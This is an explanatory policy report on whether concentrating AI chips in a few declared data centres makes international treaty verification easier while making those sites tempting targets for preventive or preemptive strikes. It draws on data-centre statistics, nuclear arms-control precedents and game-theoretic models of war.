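# Concentrating AI compute in a few facilities: easier verification and stronger incentives to strike

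## The question, and how concentrated AI compute is

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, together with the power, cooling and networks those chips need. Much of it is in very large data centres, so a government that wanted to limit AI development, or just monitor it, could start there. Some treaty proposals would have states gather their AI chips into a few declared sites, whose location and contents they would report to other parties or to an inspectorate. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit, but an enemy could also destroy a state's compute by bombing fewer places. The question is whether states can make inspection easier without making attack easier too, and how much the risk of attack should worry them if they cannot.

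### Data centres and training

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings that are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The buildings hold racks of servers, each with several chips. These are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment usually sits around the buildings or on the roof. A substation and rows of backup generators normally stand nearby.

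Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Usually, each group of chips processes a different slice of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results, all apply the same change, and start the next round. A large run has a great many rounds. Chips sit idle while they wait for each other, so the links between them have to be very fast, and fast links are easiest to build inside one building or campus. Developers have also wanted more and more chips for each run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the compute behind notable models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, mostly because companies built larger and faster clusters.

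Running a finished model, or inference, can be done at smaller and more dispersed sites than training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few GPUs can run the result. Operators also like to place inference near users for faster answers. The case for giant sites therefore rests mainly on training, and even that case may weaken. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push some companies towards spreading a single training run over several locations. Giant sites also run inference. Amazon's Project Rainier spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, and most of its chips were doing inference when Albergotti (2025) described it in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*.

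### Enrichment, and some terms from arms control

The main comparison is with uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers typically want about 90 percent. An enrichment plant raises the share by passing uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how far the operator takes the process. Similarly, a cluster of AI chips that trains a permitted model can also train a forbidden one. In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran agreed to enrich uranium only at its Natanz plant for fifteen years, with international inspectors present.

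The comparison has limits. A centrifuge hall can fit inside a mountain and needs modest power, whereas the largest AI data centres can draw more power than San Diego uses on average, which is about 800 megawatts (MW) according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

Most of the subject's vocabulary also comes from arms control. *Verification* means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, as when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency take samples at an enrichment plant and check the seals on its equipment. *Breakout* means rushing, openly or secretly, to gain a forbidden capability before others can stop it. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. With AI, a state might switch its declared chips to a forbidden training run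 and bet on finishing before anyone reacted.

A *preventive strike* is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, so the attacker can choose when to strike. The standard case is Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb and was not about to get one. A *preemptive strike* is an attack by a state that believes its rival will attack within hours or days and tries to strike first. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, although historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack.

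*Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Missile submarines hidden at sea support it because no first strike could catch them all. Bombers parked close together at one known airfield undermine it because whoever attacks first may destroy them all, which gives their owner a reason to send them off early. The worry is that a few declared data centres might undermine crisis stability in the same way.

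### Buildings, countries and owners

Concentration here means the share of a capability located in its few largest sites. People also use the word for the share held by a few countries or companies, which is much higher.

Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance was in the United States in March 2025 and about 15 percent was in China, based on a sample covering an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also puts the United States' share at around 75 percent for 2025, and the European Union's at less than 5 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for China, just over 5 percent, but it measures what Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled chips, rather than what is located in China.

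Ownership is about as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter.

Neither figure measures how many sites hold the compute. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, yet none of the five largest known sites is Google's. At the end of 2025 it held roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The fifth-largest site today has 769,000, so Google's compute needs at least seven sites, unless Epoch AI has missed a very large Google campus. Concentration by site matters most directly for the argument here, because inspections and missile strikes both target particular sites. Concentration by country and by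 owner matters indirectly. A country with most of the chips has more to declare and more to lose, and a government can deal with five owners more easily than with five hundred.

### The largest sites

In March 2025 the largest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues could find was Colossus in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and a power requirement of about 300 MW. They extrapolated the trend to a leading system of about 500,000 H100-equivalents and 600 MW in June 2026. A second Memphis site went well past that projection. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing land there in February 2025, and by June 2026 the site had roughly 440,000 chips, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, and 946 MW of power.

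It has grown since, and in early December 2026 it led Epoch AI's list by both measures. "IT power" in the table is the power capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
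| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

H100-equivalents overstate the number of physical chips when the chips are newer than the H100. At the June ratio of about 2.5 to one, Colossus 2 would now hold nearly 600,000 physical chips. Power is also an imperfect guide to compute. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than Abilene's recent Nvidia chips. China's known sites are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a large campus in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, under 6 percent of the Colossus 2 figure.

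Two rough estimates put the five sites' share of the world's AI compute at about 13 percent and about 10 percent. The first is based on power. Epoch AI's list of 99 data centres adds up to 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, of which the top five have 4.4 GW, or 28 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the whole list covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, so the five sites hold about 13 percent if compute roughly follows power. The 90 percent confidence interval on coverage is 30 to 79 percent, which gives the five sites a share of between 8 and 22 percent. The second estimate is based on chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, with the stock roughly tripling each year. If that pace held, the world would now have somewhat over 45 million, and the five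 sites' 4.85 million would be about a tenth of the total. Colossus 2 alone accounts for 3 or 4 percent of the world's AI compute.

AI compute is not very concentrated compared with uranium enrichment. Iran did nearly all its enrichment at two sites, Natanz and Fordow. Inspectors would have to cover around a hundred sites to see even half the world's AI compute, and destroying the five largest sites would leave more than three quarters of it intact, probably closer to nine tenths.

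The largest site's share of the world's AI compute has probably stayed about level, because compute at the largest site and compute worldwide have been growing at nearly the same rate. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Construction already under way would take Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to 2,263 MW in 2028.

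A rival government that feared one particular AI project would care how much of that project's compute sat in one place, so share of world compute may be the wrong measure for it. Individual developers' compute is much more concentrated than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for the AI developer Anthropic at the end of 2025. About 500,000 of those, or two fifths, were at New Carlisle. SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites together held nearly nine tenths of that company's total. Both companies' arrangements have changed since (Anthropic now rents capacity in Memphis as well), but a strike on one or two sites could set a single developer back much further than it would set back the world.

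### What the figures miss

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images, then estimates each site's power from its visible cooling equipment or, where known, its number of chips. This works best for the largest sites. Those below 100 MW are harder to find and could together hold a lot of compute. Coverage also leans towards the United States and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Some large buildings are hard to assess from satellite images. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious external cooling, and one such building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Barnett adds that states may keep large numbers of AI chips in sensitive military data centres, which a database built on public records would probably miss.

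For the sites on the list, Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Its compute estimates are less certain, because the analysts often have to infer which chips a building contains. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 they cut their figure for Huawei's site at Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 after revising their view of the mix of chips inside, while the power estimate barely changed. Epoch AI's estimate of the world total starts with sales by the main chip designers, so it includes some chips that are still waiting to be installed, leaves out smaller makers and does not subtract retired chips.

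The word "site" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI treats a campus of several buildings as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. That suits an inspectorate, which might station one team there, but a military planner would count the buildings, the substations and the cooling plant separately.

The ranking of the largest sites is therefore better supported than any claim about the rest, which is a problem because the success of a verification scheme depends on those other sites.

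### The argument in four premises

The claim that concentration helps inspectors and tempts attackers at the same time depends on four premises.

1. Fewer sites are easier to verify.
2. Fewer sites are easier to destroy.
3. Verification adds to what an attacker knows.
4. In a crisis, these facts make an attack more likely.

Each can fail separately, and each failure weakens a different part of the argument. Gathering chips into a few sites does little for verification if enough of them stay outside. Barnett argues that the absolute amount of untracked hardware matters, because even when most hardware is easy to track, a remainder large enough for one big training run can undermine the regime. States would then be accepting the danger of concentration for very little benefit.

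Having few sites does not necessarily make them easy to destroy either. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, since losing transformers or cooling can take a large cluster offline. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. But a cluster can be taken offline without being destroyed, and a state with only a few sites can spend more on defending each one.

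Epoch AI's work casts most doubt on the premise that an attacker would learn something useful from inspections. If a research institute can use permits and commercial satellite images to publish the location, power supply and probable chip type of the world's largest data centres, a hostile intelligence service presumably already has that information. Inspection would harm the inspected state only if it revealed something more, such as the interior layout or which hall runs which work. In that case, the state faces a transparency–security trade-off, because the information that proves its compliance also helps an attacker. Even if inspectors revealed nothing useful, the sites would still be few and large, so the danger from concentration itself would remain.

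The step from vulnerability to attack is the least automatic of the four. Many things are easy to destroy, but nobody attacks them because the victim would retaliate or the attacker would gain too little. Verification may also remove the motive for a preventive strike, because a state that can see its rival's chips doing permitted work has less reason to fear a breakout.

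## What concentration does for verification

To lose that fear, a state has to be confident that its rival's declared chips are doing permitted work and that the rival has no other large stock of chips. Gathering chips into fewer sites makes the declared ones much easier to check but does far less to rule out hidden ones.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), attribute the difference to what a state can prove. A state can let inspectors in to confirm that a building contains what it declared, but it has no comparable way to show that it has no secret building. It can only supply evidence until its rivals find it hard to believe that one exists. Inspection regimes therefore start with declarations, which are limited in number and easy to test, and search separately for anything undeclared.

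### Sampling the declared sites

Suppose a state declares N sites and breaks the rules at m of them, and inspectors have time to visit k sites at random. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k sites out of N, and C(N−m, k) of those choices contain only honest sites. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the inspectors miss every cheating site, so the chance that they visit at least one is

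1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

If one of N sites is cheating, inspectors who visit k different sites at random have a k/N chance of including it. Ten visits are certain to include the cheating site if there are 10 sites, but have only a 5 percent chance if there are 200. If five of the 200 sites are cheating, ten visits have about a 23 percent chance of including at least one, and inspectors would need 74 visits to reach 90 percent. For the 99 data centres on Epoch AI's list, ten visits would find a single cheating site about one time in ten.

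Inspectors can return, and if they visited ten of 200 sites at random each month, they would have a 46 percent chance over a year of finding a single site that cheated throughout. But a forbidden training run might last only days, and then most of those visits would come too late. The largest benefit of concentration is probably that with only ten sites, inspectors could stop sampling and station a permanent team at each one.

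The formula overstates the chance of detection because it counts every visit to a cheating site as a success. If inspectors notice a violation only half the time, visiting each of ten sites once gives them a 50 percent chance of catching a single cheating site. The formula also covers only declared sites, because inspectors choose which sites to visit from the declared list.

### Uranium enrichment under the 2015 agreement

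The closest working model is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action). Iran then had about 19,000 centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow. It agreed to enrich uranium only at Natanz and, for ten years, to use no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. It could keep 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow but could not put uranium in them. Iran also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to cut its stock of enriched uranium from roughly 10,000 kg to 300 kg.

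Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The US government estimated that the agreement lengthened Iran's from two or three months to at least a year. Having fewer centrifuges slowed enrichment, and a smaller, less enriched uranium stock left more of it to do. The one-site rule added little to breakout time, since 5,060 centrifuges would have worked about as fast in two plants as in one. But it gave inspectors a simple test, because any enrichment elsewhere in Iran was a violation, whatever its purpose.

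At a declared plant, inspectors take the opening stock of uranium, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what is physically there. They weigh the cylinders themselves and take samples to measure enrichment. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits, and surface swabs pick up stray particles. In January 2023, after the agreement had broken down and Iran was enriching at Fordow again, swabs there contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent when Iran had declared 60 percent, a discrepancy Iran blamed on unintended fluctuations.

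Iran had started building both plants in secret, so the negotiators arranged for inspectors to monitor more than the declared sites. They were also to monitor Iran's production of key centrifuge parts for twenty years and of uranium concentrate for twenty-five. A secret plant would then have needed its own secret supply of both.

The auditing method used for uranium works poorly for AI chips. Diverted uranium leaves a gap in the books, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before. Inspectors can estimate a site's capacity by counting its chips, but they need other evidence to determine how the chips were used.

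### Article V of a draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for gathering chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans, and they drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Some well-known models of 2025 had already used several times the 10^24 limit.

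Article V covers any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents that shares a location or a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. The chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do a run that requires approval without getting it, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

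Each state would have to keep every larger cluster in a facility it had declared to the treaty's technical body. Within 120 days, it would submit a register of its clusters, giving their locations, the types and numbers of chips, serial numbers where available, and the links between chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would need physical access, which might mean that they could reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. States would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. If a state still had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could require it to consolidate further, which would lower N in the formula.

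These duties would change small sites more than the largest ones. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, under private ownership, provided that inspectors could secure and monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Most of the gain for inspectors would come from closing thousands of small sites. Article V does not require the largest sites to grow, although the relocated chips would need space somewhere. A state could therefore have far fewer sites to inspect without putting much more of its compute in its top five, which matters for the risk of attack. Scher and colleagues see one advantage in consolidated chips being more exposed, because other states could disable them more easily if a party broke the treaty.

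The timetable looks too tight. Article V gives states 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, but the plan in the same document expects authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest only in the second year. An honest state could miss the deadline by more than a year, and its rivals would meanwhile struggle to tell whether it was late or cheating.

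A more serious difference from the Iran agreement is that Article V leaves the existing chips in place, so it does not lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the banned level in under three hours. At the same rate, Colossus 2 would need about 11 minutes to pass that level and about 19 hours for a run a hundred times larger. These times optimistically assume that an entire site can work on one run at half its peak speed, but more realistic times would still be far below Iran's one-year breakout time. Concentrating chips may even shorten breakout time, because it connects more of them by the fast links that training needs.

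Scher and colleagues accept this weakness. They write that destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Their draft would allow limits on new chip production and relies on monitoring for the rest. Occasional visits would be of little use with breakout times this short, and a separate article requires continuous checks at every declared site.

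### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors at a declared site have to confirm that the operator has described each computing job truthfully, that the rules allow the job, and that the chips ran nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could do this without taking away the operator's models or data.

Inspectors could test a description by re-running part of the job. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspectors pick a random interval, start from the earlier copy, repeat the declared steps on chips that both sides trust, and check whether the result is close to the later copy. A skilled cheat might fake the copies, so the method needs further tests to detect this.

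Inspectors could add up the chip-hours to test whether the chips did anything else. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 7 million of them, 200,000 are left over. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, those could supply about 7 × 10^23 operations, nearly enough for a banned run. That gap is less than 3 percent of the month's chip-hours, at a site with under 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Power meters and other sensors would help narrow the gap, because chips doing undeclared work would draw more electricity than the declared jobs need.

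Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own, so a regime that used several would have backups.

| Layer | At a declared site | Against hidden clusters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the jobs they run | Chips refuse to run forbidden jobs | Hackers have often broken such features, and repairs may mean replacing the chips |
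| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Tamper-proof servers refuse forbidden jobs | Full coverage needs redesigned networking hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings reveal work that declared jobs do not explain | Inspectors trace chips from factory to destruction | Readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Staff, builders and suppliers report secret sites | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
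| Interviews | Inconsistent answers expose a false declaration | Same method | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Same method | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Fewer sites would mean fewer buildings to guard, fewer hidden rooms to look for and fewer teams to train, but not much less equipment. Baker and colleagues think that precise monitoring might need a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, and putting the same chips in fewer buildings would not change that number.

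Large sites also make small percentage errors more dangerous. One percent of Colossus 2 is 14,750 H100-equivalents, which could pass the 10^24 limit in about 19 hours. The same number of chips spread over a hundred sites would be much harder to use for a single run. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kg, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb.

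One remedy is to slow the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry a finished model's input and output text, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. For training purposes, a giant site would then behave like thousands of small ones. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but not access to the operator's code. The limits would also obstruct permitted training, so they suit sites that only run finished models.

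Most of this equipment is not ready. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They favour separate monitoring devices over new features inside AI chips, partly because rivals could inspect simple devices together and perhaps deploy them within months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that some experts expect hardware-based methods to reach production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think that methods good enough for rival states are impossible.

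Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could begin much sooner. They depend on large projects involving many people, and projects may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work. If nothing else satisfied both sides, states could switch their chips off and let inspectors watch them. Concentration helps most in that case, because a small team can easily confirm that a hall is drawing no power. However, the owners would lose all the income from their chips.

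### Looking for undeclared sites

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, leaving aside small violations that add up across several parts. Suppose inspectors have a 23 percent chance of catching a state that cheats at declared sites and a 30 percent chance of finding a secret cluster. If consolidation raised the first figure to 100 percent, the state would build a secret cluster instead, and its chance of being caught would rise only from 23 percent to 30.

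States' ability to find a secret cluster depends mainly on its size. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, because satellites can detect the buildings, the power lines and the heat. They think sites with 10,000 are probably findable too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

Verification is harder when compute is spread across many smaller facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 10 MW of IT power would run about 12,000 H100-equivalents and 0.1 MW about 120. From outside, a mid-sized cluster's power use is not distinctive, since hospitals, hotels, cold stores and supermarkets also draw steady loads.

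Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. Inspectors would record chips as they left the factory and check random samples of them until the chips were destroyed. This works because chip production is highly concentrated. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. This concentration in manufacturing already exists, and it probably does more to prevent secret sites than moving chips into a few large campuses would.

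Tracking is weakest for chips that have already left the factory. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Harack and colleagues point out that the world's compute is finite, so every chip that inspectors account for leaves fewer for secret use. But if the world has about 45 million H100-equivalents and inspectors account for 99 percent of them, 450,000 are still unaccounted for, about a third of the capacity of Colossus 2.

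A short list of declared sites indirectly helps the search for undeclared ones. Any large cluster not on the list is a violation, as with enrichment outside Natanz, so whoever finds it does not have to prove what it was doing. Legitimate chip shipments also go to few places, so an unusual delivery is easier to notice. If fewer sites need routine visits, more inspectors can follow up suspicions.

Inspectors would have the best chance of finding a site while it is under construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea only in demanding conditions. Few companies make suitable pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions, so monitoring both would be the best way to detect such a project. Once the data centre was running, it would be much harder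 to detect, although maintenance might reveal it.

The draft treaty provides challenge inspections for suspected sites on land. The host state would have to grant access within 24 hours and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Twenty random visits among 1,000 plausible buildings would have a 2 percent chance of finding one hidden cluster, so the inspections would be useful only after intelligence agencies had narrowed the search. The draft requires consensus on the treaty's council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

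### Military sites and algorithmic progress

Military data centres are an obvious place to hide chips, but they are also where an honest state has the best reasons to keep inspectors out. Barnett notes that refusing an inspection does damage even if the building contains nothing forbidden, because rivals cannot know that. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. That might make the treaty acceptable to armed forces, but it would leave the weakest checks at the sites that raise the most suspicion. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran could delay access to a suspect site for up to 24 days. Uranium particles are hard to clean up in that time, but a few trucks could remove a small cluster overnight.

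A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is too slow for a banned run today, unless a developer can combine many such clusters over the internet. But the compute needed to reach the same level of ability keeps falling. The estimates that Barnett collects, the latest from 2026, put the fall at anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Limits based on compute would remain useful for much longer at the low end of that range than at the high end.

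If training requirements fall 3-fold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today, a hundred times the treaty's limit, would take 10^24 after a little over four years. At 60-fold a year, that drop would take less than 14 months. A run within the treaty's limit could then produce a model that the treaty was supposed to prevent, and 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in two years. To keep the same protection, negotiators would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate. After one year, the limit would be about five chips at the slow rate and about a quarter of a chip at the fast rate. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

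Their answer is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Concentrating chips does little to enforce such a restriction, because researchers can work far from any data centre and can test some of their ideas on few chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that states could hold a fixed limit forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, which still need the most compute, while governments prepare defences against abilities that will later need much less compute. On that view, concentration would help inspectors most in the first years of an agreement. The large sites would remain just as exposed to attack after much of that benefit had gone.

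## What makes a concentrated site worth striking

A large data centre is vulnerable to attack whether or not anyone has a reason to strike it. A government might strike one to stop a rival from becoming stronger later (prevention) or because it believes the rival is about to attack (preemption). If the two are already at war, it might strike to weaken the enemy or force it to give in. Inspection can weaken the motive for prevention, but it does almost nothing to reduce the motives for a wartime strike.

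### Prevention

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each can then expect 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each more than 40. If they fight anyway, something must have kept them from finding such a split or from trusting each other to respect it.

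One obstacle is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has good reasons to bluff. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced what it knew. Inspections could help in a case like this, because a government can believe what its own inspectors have counted.

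Verification helps less when a state cannot commit itself to a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even if both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for ten years. If the stronger state attacks now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of the total value, so it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 560. After one year, however, the weaker state's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.9. The weaker state might offer the whole first year's 100 to delay the war, but from then on it could demand 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72 a year, leaving the stronger state 28. The stronger state would get only 100 + 9 × 28 = 352 by waiting, which is less than 560, so it attacks.

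Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 650 and the rising state 350, since the rising state can expect only 240 from a war today. But the rising state would have no reason to honour that deal once it was strong. The declining state would not attack if the shift in power were small enough. If the rising state's chance of winning went from 0.3 to only 0.4, for example, the declining state would collect 712 by waiting.

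A state that expects its rival's next training run to produce a decisive military advantage is in the declining state's position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race to build AI far beyond human ability. It argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of war before one state builds such AI. (The essay calls this war "pre-emptive", but by the definitions used here it would be preventive.) The argument for a preventive attack is much weaker if AI adds to military strength gradually, or if two states reach the same level within a few months of each other.

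Concentration may make the shift in power easier to stop, though it does not cause the shift. The declining state in the example had to fight a war. If its rival's rise had depended on one training site, the declining state might have hoped to get the same result from a single raid, provided the rival did not respond by starting the war itself. This hope would be more realistic against a single developer than against a country, because a developer may have two fifths or more of its compute at one site.

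Powell describes another motive for attack, which does not depend on a shift in power. A state may find that defending itself against a rival indefinitely would cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. Capacity at the largest AI site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so keeping up with a rival's AI programme could become very expensive.

Inspectors can offer only limited reassurance if breakout takes minutes or hours, because a rival that complies today could still break the agreement tomorrow. Accurate information can also be alarming. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Inspectors could have a similar effect if they truthfully reported that a rival was pulling far ahead in permitted work.

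An agreement on compute also faces a commitment problem. Powell notes that states find it hard to bargain over things that affect their future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights, because a concession now invites further demands. A state that gave up chips might worry about having less leverage in later negotiations.

### Preemption

The standard account of preemption comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). In his example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

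A government in this position has to compare two mistakes. Let *p* be the chance, in its judgement, that the rival is going to attack. If the rival was going to attack, striking first saves an amount *a*, compared with waiting for the blow. If the rival was not going to attack, striking first starts a needless war, which costs *c*. The expected gain from striking is therefore

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*

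and this is positive when

*p* > *c* / (*a* + *c*)

Suppose a needless war would do 70 units of harm. If an attack were coming and striking first would prevent 30 units of harm, the government should wait unless it thinks an attack is at least 70 percent likely. If striking first would prevent 70 units, the threshold drops to 50 percent. A warning that was too weak to act on can now be strong enough, even though the government is no more aggressive and the rival has done nothing new.

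Anything that makes it worse to be hit first raises *a*. A state that moves all its bombers to one airfield has more to lose by waiting, so its threshold falls. Its rival can see this and has to raise its estimate of *p*. If the rival's bombers are also at one airfield, the rival's threshold falls too, and the first state has to raise its own estimate of *p*.

Schelling found that between two perfectly informed and rational players, the outcome jumps from no deliberate attack to a certain one when either side's chance of attacking irrationally passes a threshold. Fear does not build up step by step until somebody fires. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Both *a* and *c* are then 0.5, so the threshold is one half. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, both see that the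 other still prefers to wait, so both wait. If one side's chance is 80 percent, the other has to attack in self-defence, and the first side, knowing this, attacks as well.

When governments rely on imperfect warnings, the risk of attack can build up gradually. An operator may mistake an incoming aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an aircraft. With the same equipment, he can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will accept more false alarms. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has reason to accept more false alarms too. Depending on how strongly each reacts to the other, the two may settle at a higher level of risk or keep accepting more false alarms until one of them attacks. Warnings about data centres could be especially hard to interpret, since a sudden loss of power might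 be an equipment fault, a criminal hack or the start of a war.

Schelling's remedy was to make sure that each side could strike back after being hit. He reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving. Some arms control treaties followed the same logic. According to The Moscow Times (2026), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 codified the principle that neither superpower should be able to protect itself fully from retaliation.

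### Ten warheads on one missile

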